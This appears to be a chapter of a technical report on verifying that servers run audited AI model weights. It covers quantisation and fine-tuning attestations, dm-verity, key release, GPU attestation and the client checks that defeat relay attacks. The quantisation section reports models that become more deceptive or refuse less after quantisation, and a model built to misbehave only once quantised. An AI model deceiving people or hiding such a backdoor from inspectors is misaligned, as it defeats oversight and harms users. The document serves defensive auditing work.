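So far the server has been running exactly the files that the inspector examined. Often it will run a quantised copy instead, because that is cheaper. A simple 4-bit method takes the 16-bit weights in groups of 128 and finds the smallest value $a$ and the largest value $b$ in each group. Four bits can distinguish 16 levels, so the method spaces 16 values evenly between $a$ and $b$ and replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest:

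$$s = \frac{b-a}{15}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w-a}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = a + s\,q.$$

If a group's weights run from −0.30 to 0.30, the step $s$ is 0.04, and a weight of 0.11 becomes 0.10. The file stores only the level number $q$ for each weight, plus $a$ and $s$ for each group. The 140 GB model shrinks to about 37 GB and gets a new hash.

When the weights are open and the quantisation tool is deterministic, anyone can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. With secret weights, the conversion can take place inside a TEE, as in the prepare protocol. Chantasantitam and colleagues give a general definition that covers quantisation, fine-tuning and *pruning* (removing weights that matter little):

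$$M' = \mathrm{Opt}\big(M,\, K,\, T,\, [A,\, D]\big).$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $K$ its tokenizer, $T$ the settings, and $\mathrm{Opt}$ one of a fixed list of known procedures. The adapter $A$ and dataset $D$, shown in square brackets, are optional. The attestation contains a hash of each input, a hash of the new model $M'$, an identifier for the procedure, and evidence that the GPU was genuine and in confidential mode. A user who finds the hash of $M'$ in a server's report can trace it to the hash of $M$ in the inspector's log.

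Quantising Llama-3.1-8B in this way took 813 seconds, compared with 774 seconds in the same TEE without the hashing and attestation. The extra 39 seconds are 4.8% of the total, and the developer spends them once per quantised copy.

### Whether the findings still hold after quantisation

The attestation proves where $M'$ came from, but not that it behaves like $M$. Schnabl and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and use the prepare attestation to convince others that an audit of the quantised version is "a valid approximation". Their tests did find similar toxicity rates, with 10 toxic responses out of 500 at 2 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. But with so few toxic responses, the test could easily miss a substantial change in the underlying rate, and it covers only one kind of bad behaviour.

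Other studies found larger changes. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared a 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with quantised versions on 300 prompts per test:

| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows ordinary instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Goes along with deceptive requests | 42.7% | 47.0% | 53.7% |
| Complies with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 19.0% |

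At 4 bits the model followed ordinary instructions about as well as before, but it was considerably more likely to deceive. With 300 prompts, the 11-point rise in deception is unlikely to be chance. The 4-point rise in unsafe compliance might be, and at 8 bits that rate fell slightly. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safeguards need a fresh audit after quantisation.

An operator who checks only whether a quantised model still writes well could miss a drop in how often it refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of six models and various quantisation formats. In nine of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points, while the main measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. The 68-point fall was in a version of Llama 3.2 with about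 a billion weights, whose quality score rose.

The method of quantisation seems to matter at least as much as the number of bits. Seven of the nine cases were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Copies in GGUF, a format common on personal computers, changed by less than three points at 4 to 8 bits. "Quantised to 4 bits" is therefore too vague for an inspector to approve. The record has to include the method and its settings, as Chantasantitam and colleagues' attestation does.

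The wider literature is mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work in which moderate quantisation sometimes made models *more* resistant to attempts to get round their safeguards, and larger models behaved more consistently across methods. Kadadekar's largest models have about 7 billion weights, so the 70-billion-weight model may well degrade less, but the inspector could test it instead of guessing.

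Some findings are less likely than others to hold for a quantised copy. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" sensitive information, and an inspector might confirm that the model no longer reveals it. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work in which quantisation restored as much as 83% of such information. This may be because unlearning changes many weights only slightly, so rounding can cancel the changes.

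These are accidents, but a dishonest developer could also exploit the gap. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) showed that a model can be built to look harmless at full precision and misbehave once it is quantised. Attesting the conversion would not prevent this, because the TEE would carry out the conversion correctly and sign an accurate record of it.

The inspector should therefore test the copy the operator will serve, and publish that copy's root hash. An attested conversion is still useful, because it shows that the new copy is a rounded version of a model the inspector already knows. The inspector can then rerun its automated tests, which take minutes to hours on a GPU for a small model, and have its experts repeat only their most important checks.

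### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, often to suit one customer. Unlike quantisation, it is meant to change the model's behaviour, so an inspector has less reason to expect earlier findings to still apply. The review in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs* notes that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

Chantasantitam and colleagues' definition also covers fine-tuning, with $D$ as the training data. A user learns only the hash of the dataset the developer used, so somebody still has to read the data or test the resulting model. Hashing and attestation added at most 2.3% to the running time for the three models tested.

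Fine-tuning a model also takes much more memory than running it, so a TEE may not have enough for a large model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the provider fine-tunes on ordinary hardware and samples of the work are checked afterwards. The system starts from a published hash of the base model and divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. The provider stores the values at the edges of every block and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a TEE recomputes each one and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

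If a fraction $f$ of the blocks is false and the customer checks $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

If 1% of the blocks are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching the provider, but if only one block in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 3%. Sampling is therefore well suited to catching a provider who skips much of the training to save money, but weaker against one who needs to alter only a few steps.

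### Adapters loaded at run time

Fine-tuning doesn't have to produce a new set of weight files. The popular LoRA method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter. For a table of weights $W$ with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, the adapter might consist of two thin tables, $B$ with 16 columns and $A$ with 16 rows. The model then computes with

$$W' = W + BA.$$

The table $W$ has 67 million entries, and $A$ and $B$ together have about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. If the operator adds $BA$ to $W$ and saves the result, the weight files and their hash change. But the server can instead keep the adapter in a separate file and apply it while the model runs. The base model's root hash then still matches, although users are talking to a fine-tuned model.

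Imamura describes the same weakness in ordinary programs that load a shared library at run time. Someone can replace the library without changing the program's hash, so the platform has to attest to the library separately. For a language model, the software that loads the weights would have to record every adapter it applies, or refuse any that the inspector has not approved. Chantasantitam and colleagues' attestations for individual answers include hashes of the model and the tokenizer but no separate hash for an adapter, so anyone using them would have to hash the adapter as part of the model.

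The inspector has to test the base model and the adapter together, because testing either alone doesn't show how they behave in combination. This becomes impractical if the operator offers many adapters. If customers can switch on any combination of ten adapters, for example, there are 1,024 possible models, all with the same base hash.

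## Proving that a server has loaded the recorded weights

The inspector has tested the 140 GB model and published its root hash, but the operator can still put any files on the server's disk. The server reads the weights from disk after the launch measurement $m$ is taken, so two servers that start the same software and then load different models have the same $m$. Tinfoil describes this as the difference between launch state and run-time state.

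To prove that a server has loaded the recorded weights, engineers can build the weights into the machine image, hash them as they load, check every disk block against a root hash, or encrypt the weights and release the key only to an approved server. With any of these methods, they also have to extend the proof to the GPUs, because the model runs there and not on the processor that signs the attestation report.

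### Building the weights into the machine image

The simplest approach is to include the weights in the virtual machine's boot image, so that $m$ covers them along with everything else. Nobody then has to trust additional software to hash them correctly.

But the report would contain a single value for the whole image. To check that it covers the inspected weights, someone has to rebuild the image from the inspected files and compare the values. Users can't do this if the weights are secret, so they can't check the serving software either, even if its source code is public. Anyone with the image would also have the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for running models inside TEEs, assumes that the image is not confidential and warns against putting the developer's secrets in it.

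Maintenance is also awkward because every security patch to the operating system requires a new 140 GB image and a new $m$. Tinfoil prefers to keep one image for the software and attach different models to it. A virtual machine also normally keeps most of a large image on disk, outside the memory that the hardware measures at launch, so putting the weights in the image does not solve the original problem. Tinfoil notes that Amazon and the Confidential Containers project protect operating-system images with the same kind of disk check that it uses for weights.

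### Hashing the weights as they load

Software that $m$ covers can instead hash the weights when they arrive and put the result in the report. Chantasantitam and colleagues do this to attest individual answers, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU:

1. A program in the confidential virtual machine copies the weights and tokenizer from disk into protected memory and hashes them.
2. It runs the model on the user's query.
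3. It writes hashes of the model, tokenizer, query and answer into the report field $d$, together with the nonce.
4. The processor adds the launch measurement and a code that only this processor can compute. A separate Intel enclave checks the code and signs the report, so that people elsewhere can verify it.

The program has to run the copy that it hashed, so that the operator cannot swap the file in between.

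This method works with any file format, and the program can compute whichever kind of hash the inspector published. One machine image can serve many models, because the report identifies the loaded weights by their hash, which the user compares with the inspector's. The main weakness is that somebody has to check the program's source code. The server also needs enough protected memory to hold the weights. If it leaves them on disk and fetches parts as needed, the program has to check those parts on each read.

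Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the cost on three small models:

| Model | Size | Hashing | One query, in total | A 50-prompt session, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 GB | 27 s | 43 s | 256 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 GB | 16 s | 41 s | 490 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 7 GB | 15 s | 30 s | 249 s |

For Llama, hashing took most of the time for a single query but only about 11% of the 50-prompt session, because the program hashes the model once per session. Producing the signed evidence took about a second. A public server would hash the weights once at startup and then answer thousands of people, so hashing would add negligible time per answer.

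The startup delay could still be a nuisance for large models. Hashing 15 GB in 27 seconds is about 0.55 GB per second. At that speed, the 140 GB model would take around 4 minutes, and Kimi K2, a 554 GB open model, around 17 minutes. These estimates assume that hashing time grows in proportion to model size. Hashing several shards at once on different processor cores could be much faster, provided the disk can read the data fast enough.

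### Checking every disk block

Tinfoil's Modelwrap leaves the checking to the operating system. It uses dm-verity, the Linux component that compares disk blocks with a Merkle tree, and works as follows:

1. Modelwrap downloads one revision of the model from Hugging Face and compares the files with the site's checksums.
2. It packs the files into a disk image with a hash tree and outputs the root hash.
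3. The operator starts the confidential virtual machine with the root hash on the kernel's *command line*, a short list of settings that the core of the operating system receives when it starts. The launch measurement covers this list.
4. The inference engine, which is the program that runs the model, asks the kernel for the weight files. dm-verity fetches each block, hashes it and follows the tree up to the root.
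5. If the result matches the root hash on the command line, the engine receives the block. If it doesn't, the kernel returns an input/output error, as it would for a faulty disk, and the engine never sees the data.

An operator might try to substitute a cheaper model. If it replaces the disk image but keeps the root hash, the reads fail and the model never loads. If it also replaces the root hash, the reads succeed, but the launch measurement no longer matches the one users expect. The operator could also leave the right image in place at first and change it later. Tinfoil cites this attack as its reason for not relying on a signature check after download. The attack fails against dm-verity, which checks each block as the server reads it from the disk.

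Android phones have used this mechanism since 2013 to detect changes to their system software, so it is well tested. It requires no changes to the inference engine, so Tinfoil can run the public version of vLLM, a popular engine, and nobody has to review a custom version.

The hash tree takes up 0.8% extra storage. Tinfoil also has to package the model once, which took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for the 554 GB model. Loading from a fast solid-state disk with nothing cached took about 80% longer with verification than without it. Tinfoil expects a newer Linux version to improve such reads by about 35%. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the server no longer reads them from disk, so dm-verity doesn't affect the speed of its answers.

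dm-verity guards only the disk to which it is attached. It would not stop the engine from downloading a different model over the network or reading one from a second disk. The measured settings therefore have to fix where the engine gets its weights, and somebody has to read those settings to make sure. A report from just after launch also does not show that the server has loaded the model yet, only that it can't get anything else from that disk.

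For a server dedicated to one inspected model, dm-verity looks like the better choice because it protects every read and requires no changes to the engine. Hashing at load is suitable when the server switches between models, or when the inspector has published a kind of hash that dm-verity cannot enforce.

### Releasing the key only to an approved server

A developer with secret weights can also encrypt them, keep the encrypted files in ordinary storage, and give out the key only after checking a server's attestation report. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a *key management service* holds the key. The program in the TEE sends the service a report containing a temporary public key. If the report passes, the service encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. Only the program that holds the matching private key can read the reply, so an operator can't get the weights'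 key by intercepting the reply or by passing on a report from somebody else's server.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service:

| Location | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own service | Convenient, often with built-in support for checking TEEs | Anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
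| A machine belonging to the developer | An attacker cannot change the rules through the cloud account | The developer has to build and secure the service, and connect it over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected hardware | Hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

They also suggest keeping the service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights.

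In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for such arrangements. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the serving software that may decrypt them. The developer and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the server requests a single-use challenge and returns a report that ties together the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary key. The custodian's service checks the certificates, signatures, revocations and freshness before it releases any key.

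The Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, tries this out with a small public example. A server with an approved measurement receives the key. When Siddique changes the measurement so that it is no longer on the approved list, the service refuses to release the key. This shows that the rules work as written, but not that real hardware enforces them, because the example generates its own synthetic evidence and releases a placeholder key. The software's 91 public tests also skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers.

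The format also limits how long a server may keep the key. The server must renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if the authorisation lapses, it must stop serving and erase the key. Siddique acknowledges that the example code alone can't guarantee that the key has been erased from a production server's memory.

Key release protects the developer, but users cannot learn from it which weights the server is running. A server that has received the key for the inspected model can load another model alongside it. The developer could also give the operator an unencrypted copy of an uninspected model, bypassing the key service. If the inspector held the key, both would still be possible, although the inspector would know which servers had asked for it.

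Users therefore still need the hash. For private models, Tinfoil supports combining dm-verity, which checks the weights against the hash, with disk encryption, which keeps them secret. Only the attested server receives the decryption key.

### Extending the proof to the GPU

A processor's TEE does not automatically protect a GPU in the same machine. To reach the GPU, the weights have to leave the processor's protected memory and cross a connection that the operator could tap. Without further checks, the operator could attach a device that imitates a GPU and uses different weights.

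Recent NVIDIA GPUs can attest to themselves. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, explain the steps:

1. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU returns the nonce with measurements of its configuration, signed with a key that it creates when it starts. It certifies this key with a permanent identity key built into the chip.
3. The software follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
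4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) and compares them with the measurements.

A successful check shows that the device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode with known firmware. It does not identify the weights, because the GPU's report contains no hash of them. Identifying them still depends on the software in the virtual machine, which must send the weights only to this GPU. The software and the GPU therefore agree on encryption keys at startup and encrypt the traffic between them. Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on this encrypted session to ensure that the GPU that passed the check also performs the computation.

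*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways to move the data between the processor and GPU. In the first, software encrypts the data and puts it in ordinary shared memory, called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies it from there and decrypts it. In the second, the processor and GPU encrypt the connection in hardware, which removes the need for a bounce buffer but requires support from both chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a speed of about 10 GB per second per GPU with bounce buffers. At that rate, the 140 GB model would reach a single GPU in about 14 seconds, much less than the estimated 4 minutes for hashing it.

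A user who receives only the processor's report must also know that the measured software checked the GPU. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), in full confidential mode the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software can do this, but a person can also do it by hand without checking anything. However, the launch measurement $m$ covers the startup software, so anyone who reads its source code can see whether it performs the check.

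Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider chips with no TEE of their own. The processor or the virtualisation software can reserve such a chip for the protected program, but data travels to the chip unencrypted, and they warn that the approach "is not airtight".

### Models spread over several GPUs

The 140 GB model just fits on one NVIDIA B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory. The remaining 43 GB must hold the text of the conversations in progress. Larger models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink.

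Support for confidential virtual machines with several GPUs has changed quickly. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, each confidential virtual machine could use either one GPU or a group of eight older Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100). In the eight-GPU mode, attestation covered both the GPUs and the switches between them, but NVIDIA had removed encryption from the NVLink connections to make the mode faster. An attacker who could tap those connections inside the machine could therefore read the traffic.

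The newer Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200, encrypt NVLink in hardware. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that up to eight can now work together in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid ran their tests on such a machine. Eight B200s together have nearly 1.5 terabytes of memory, more than enough for the 554 GB Kimi K2. However, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its 2026 reference design, the operator of a setup with several GPUs must assign all of them to one confidential virtual machine.

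NVIDIA is extending the protected area from eight GPUs to a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported the announcement in January and said partners' systems were due in the second half of the year. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes a single system that encrypts its fast internal connections and provides hardware attestation. Connections between separate servers are harder to protect. In August 2025 NVIDIA listed the usual method for moving data directly between GPUs in different servers as incompatible with confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure such connections.

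### The cost per answer

Hashing and verification mostly slow startup, while encryption slows every answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 8 billion weights on an H100 with and without the TEE. The TEE reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time, from 117 to 99 tokens per second, and by 3% with 64 requests at once. It also delayed the first token by 6 milliseconds with one request and 11 milliseconds with 64.

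Other measurements range widely:

| Source | Hardware | Throughput cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | 15% with one request, 3% with 64 |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 63% with one request, falling to 35% with 64 |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |
| NVIDIA | B300s | 1–7.5%, depending on load and prompt length |

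Asad and Grunseid's experiments explain much of the spread. In confidential mode, the GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed, but communication with the chip takes longer. Handing the GPU one piece of work took 15.7 microseconds, compared with 3.5 normally. Their test program, which imitates a language model, does this about 181 times per step of text generation, and its time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled all the pieces so the processor could submit them together, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

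This also fits Cai and colleagues' results. A server handling 64 requests can produce a token for each in one step, so the requests share the fixed overhead. Schambach and colleagues reported much higher figures, possibly because the software did not batch requests this way, but they did not test that explanation.

The overhead of NVLink encryption depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. When Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion weights, confidential mode added about 1.5% overhead on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Using more GPUs than the model needs therefore increases the overhead.

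NVIDIA sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both companies benefit from low overhead figures. But Cai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found a similar 3% overhead under load, which suggests that a busy, well-run service can use the protection with little slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) advises operators to measure the overhead for their own model rather than assume a fixed percentage.

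### What protects the weights after loading

None of the four methods checks the weights again once they are in GPU memory, so from then on the TEE has to prevent changes. The processor detects tampering with the virtual machine's encrypted memory, and encryption protects the connection to the GPU. Inside the GPU the weights are unencrypted, but the chip blocks access from outside. Confidential mode also disables tools that could reveal protected data. For example, Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler could no longer trace GPU work.

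These measures stop an attacker outside the virtual machine, but an administrator may still be able to get inside. Many data centres manage their software with Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to enter a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. The administrator could then restart the inference engine with other weights without changing the launch measurement.

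Schambach and colleagues mainly want to keep secrets from the administrator, but part of their solution also helps here. They add a kernel module that hashes the running application and signs the result, and a separate service compares the hash with a list of approved applications. A simpler option for an inspected model is an image that nobody can log in to, which anyone can confirm if the image's source is public.

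The serving software may also be able to load new weights while it runs. If they come from the disk that dm-verity protects, the kernel checks them as before. A server that relies on hashing at load must hash the new weights and add the hash to its append-only register. If it skips this step, its next report will still contain the inspected model's hash, with a fresh nonce and a valid signature.

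## What the user's software must check on each connection and after each update

A server that has loaded the inspected weights can produce a signed report containing their root hash. The user's software then has to establish that the report is genuine and that it describes the server that will answer. It should make six checks before it sends the question:

1. The certificates behind the report's signature lead back to the chip manufacturer.
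2. The chip's firmware has no known serious flaws, and nobody has revoked the chip or its certificates.
3. The report is fresh.
4. The launch measurement $m$ is an approved value for the serving software.
5. The root hash of the weights is the one the inspector published.
6. The encryption key for this connection is the one in the report.

If any check fails, the software should refuse to connect.

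### The signature, the firmware and the time

Anyone can create a key and sign a report full of correct measurements, so a report proves nothing until the software checks its certificates. The software needs its own copy of the manufacturer's root certificate, because a dishonest operator would supply a false one. Tinfoil builds AMD's root certificate into its verification code. Developers can easily miss this check, since connections to an honest server work just as well without it. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests TEE-based AI services every day, noted in May 2026 that a verification program from the company Phala read verdicts from NVIDIA and Intel without checking their signatures, a flaw the registry's own tests had inherited.

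A genuine chip may still run old firmware with a known flaw, and an attacker who controls the firmware can put anything in a report. AMD therefore derives each signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers. Firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones, but not newer ones. AMD's certificate for each key states the version. The report also has a version field, but the firmware fills it in. In their review of WhatsApp's system, Hess and colleagues found that phones relied on that field. An attacker could have taken a chip with flawed firmware, written the latest version number into the report and signed it with the old version's key. Meta has since made the phones check the version in the certificate.

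Revocation can lag behind attacks. According to Hess and colleagues, signing keys that researchers extracted from AMD chips are freely available online, and AMD still issues seven-year certificates for those chips. The user's software can reject them only if it knows which chips the operator uses. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a similar ledger of every Google Cloud machine that handles Apple's AI requests. For the most sensitive components, Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors' hardware.

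How strictly the software should treat old firmware depends on whom the user distrusts. The Canadian company Cohere sells a product called Model Vault, which runs language models inside TEEs for business customers. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* says that an Intel status of "OutOfDate" produces a warning rather than a failure, and that customers should consult Intel's security advisories. A user verifying an inspected model distrusts the operator, so the software should reject any firmware version whose flaws would let the machine's owner forge a report or alter the program.

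The third check uses the nonce, which WhatsApp's system originally lacked. Its reports contained the server's public key, so only someone with the matching private key could reuse an old report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains why that was not enough. An attacker who broke into a single TEE once could copy its report and private key, then run a fake server anywhere indefinitely. With a nonce, the attacker would have to get a new report from a TEE for every connection. Meta now includes in each report a random value from the connection's opening exchange.

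### The software and the weights

A user who skips the fourth check might connect to a program that reports the inspected model's hash no matter which model it has loaded. Even when the measurement matches, the approved software may read inputs that the measurement does not cover. Hess and colleagues found two such inputs in WhatsApp's system and rated both high severity.

One was a configuration file that the confidential virtual machine read after the launch measurement. It could set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. One of these, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra library into a program. Someone inside Meta could have used it to run their own code in the TEE while the report stayed correct. Meta now restricts the characters the file may contain and rejects dangerous variables.

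The other was a set of ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to an operating system. They come from the hypervisor, the operator's software that runs virtual machines, and they can contain small programs. Hess and colleagues added a fictitious device to the tables, with a start-up program that wrote a value to a memory address they chose. When they started the virtual machine, the value appeared at that address, and the launch measurement did not change. An operator could use this method to alter the code that checks the weights. Meta has since changed its start-up software to check the tables.

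The user's software can't detect either attack, because every value it compares is correct. Someone has to examine the serving software beforehand to find anything it reads that $m$ does not cover.

A measurement can also correctly identify software that nobody should approve. According to the registry, every model that RedPill, a reseller of TEE-hosted AI, ran in Phala's format used a development version of the operating system. That version included a remote login service, and a start-up script installed the operator's login key with full privileges. The measurement covered the script, so anyone who read the script could have seen the problem. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) reports a development version on the gateway of another service, Venice.

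The fifth check compares the weights. In Tinfoil's system, the root hash is in a public configuration file, along with the software versions. The hash of that file is on the measured kernel command line. The user's software can therefore use $m$ to confirm the configuration file, then read the root hash from it. If it skips this check, the operator can run good serving software with any model.

The server must also stop if its own check fails. WhatsApp's virtual machines compared model files with a public log before loading them, but when Hess and colleagues altered a logged file, the checking program printed an error and exited, and the main service started anyway. Users had no way to tell that the check had failed. Meta fixed this before launch. Trail of Bits concludes that Meta would have found many of the system's flaws if it had tested the system with deliberately wrong inputs.

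### The key that ties the report to the connection

All five of these checks can pass while a different server gives the answer. Suppose the operator runs the inspected model on server A and a cheaper model on server B, and directs the user to B:

1. The user's software connects to B and sends a nonce.
2. B connects to A, as any user could, and forwards the nonce.
3. A returns a genuine report with the nonce, the approved measurement and the inspected root hash.
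4. B passes this report to the user's software, which finds nothing wrong with it.
5. The user sends a question to B, and the cheaper model answers.

The nonce is no help, because A will sign any nonce it receives. To prevent the attack, A's software creates a pair of encryption keys inside the TEE and puts the public one, $pk$, into the report together with the nonce $n$:

$$d = H(pk \,\|\, n).$$

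The user's software recomputes this hash and sets up the connection with $pk$. B can still pass on A's report, but it lacks the private key, so it cannot read the question. If B offers its own public key instead, the hash no longer matches. B can only carry encrypted traffic between the user and A, which is harmless. The same key exchange must also protect the reply, or B could replace A's answer with its own.

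An attested service can decrypt traffic only inside a TEE, whereas many websites decrypt it on a machine that distributes requests among their servers. Tinfoil ends the encrypted connection inside the TEE, and its client software compares the server's connection key with the one in the report. A web page can't access that key, so in browsers Tinfoil encrypts the body of each message with a second key, also in the report. The headers remain readable so that a machine in between can handle logins and billing without being able to read the question.

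The private key must never leave the TEE, and only the measured software can ensure that. Trail of Bits recommends that the TEE attest to a value computed from the connection's opening messages, following a draft IETF standard, so that each report is valid for only one connection.

Tinfoil also ties each report to its own web address, so that someone else's TEE running the same software cannot be mistaken for Tinfoil's. This helps because a stranger may have tampered with their hardware. Otherwise, it matters less to a user who only wants the inspected model, since a stranger's server with the right software and weights would give equally valid answers.

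### Checking the connection or signing every answer

Once the software has made the six checks, every answer on that connection comes from the attested server, as long as the TEE remains intact. The registry's tests took 2 to 6 seconds for most of the services that returned evidence, and 37 and 66 seconds for two others. A user may accept such a delay at the start of a session but not before every message.

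These checks can convince only the user. Both ends of an encrypted connection hold the keys that authenticate its messages, so the user could have forged the model's answer. A patient who receives dangerous advice from an approved model could not use a recording of the connection to prove to a regulator that the model gave it.

A server can link an answer to a model by signing a hash of the question, a hash of the answer and the model's identity with a key that appears in its attestation report. One report covers many answers, and each signature takes well under a millisecond. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an individual IETF draft, proposes a standard format for these signed records, called receipts. A receipt is only evidence, so the regulator still has to check the chip's certificates, firmware, measurements and weight hash.

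The regulator cannot check freshness by sending a nonce to a server that answered last month, so the receipt needs a trustworthy timestamp. The receipt also arrives after the user has sent the question, too late to prevent the wrong server from receiving that question. A service that handles both private questions and disputed answers should therefore check the connection before the user sends a question and also sign each answer.

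When Cohere launched the encrypted version of Model Vault, Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, could not establish whether verification happened once at startup or on every request. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* now states that the customer's software checks each session before sending data, and that each response includes a certificate that an application can check separately.

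### Who does the verifying

The user's own application can make the six checks. Tinfoil supplies open-source libraries for this and does not use third-party attestation services, which it considers circular. A user can instead run a *proxy*, a small program on their own machine that checks the server, encrypts each request and forwards it, so that existing applications need no changes. Bednar wrote such a proxy for Venice. Cohere supplies one too, and it follows a different procedure for each make of processor:

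| | AMD servers | Intel servers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Background check | Passport |
| Who judges the processor's evidence | The proxy on the customer's machine | Intel Trust Authority, a service run by Intel |
| Who judges the GPU's evidence | NVIDIA's service; the proxy then applies Cohere's policy | NVIDIA's service; the result goes into Intel's verdict |
| How the proxy knows the result is fresh | It sends a new nonce each time it fetches the server's key | Intel's verdict expires after a few minutes |

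In both cases the proxy confirms that the key it will encrypt with is the one in the evidence, and refuses to connect if any check fails. On the Intel servers, customers rely on Intel both to make sound chips and to judge the evidence correctly. Intel offers to prove that its service ran unmodified software, but the proof is an attestation from its own SGX hardware, so customers still rely on Intel.

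Cohere writes the policy that lists the accepted measurements, so a positive result from either procedure shows only that the server matches Cohere's list. Cohere publishes its policies in signed releases, and the results include a hash of the policy used, so customers can check that it matches the published policy. To show that the server runs an inspected model, the inspector would have to supply the policy, or at least the weight hashes in it.

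Model Vault's app also shows a green shield with details of the attestation. Cohere warns that this display is only informational, because nothing connects it to the customer's requests. The details could be accurate for one server while the requests go to another, as in the relay attack.

### Servers behind the first one

The user's encrypted connection often ends at a front server, which passes the question to a model server. The user's software checks the front server's TEE, and the software in that TEE checks the next server's. Each later check has to be as strict as the user's own.

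The registry found a gap in the NEAR AI service. Its front server confirmed that each model server was an up-to-date Intel TEE, but the list of approved software was empty, so any program in such a TEE would have passed. One client program made up for this by checking the model servers itself. It also compared the reported model name with the requested one, and on 5 May 2026 it detected that a Qwen model had replaced the requested DeepSeek model. A dishonest operator could have reported the expected name, so users need the weight hash.

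Tinfoil's front server is stricter. Its measured code includes a fixed table that matches each model to a public code repository. But it accepts the latest release from that repository, so if Tinfoil published a release with different weights, the front server's own measurement would stay the same. The new release would be public, but no connection would fail. A user who needs particular weights can ask the front server which release and measurement it has accepted for each model, then look up the root hash in that release. Each response also identifies the model server that produced it.

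### Why approved measurements need public source code

The fourth check is meaningful only if somebody has already connected the approved measurement to software that people can read. The source code must be available, at least to the inspector, and the build must be *reproducible*, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same bytes and therefore the same measurement.

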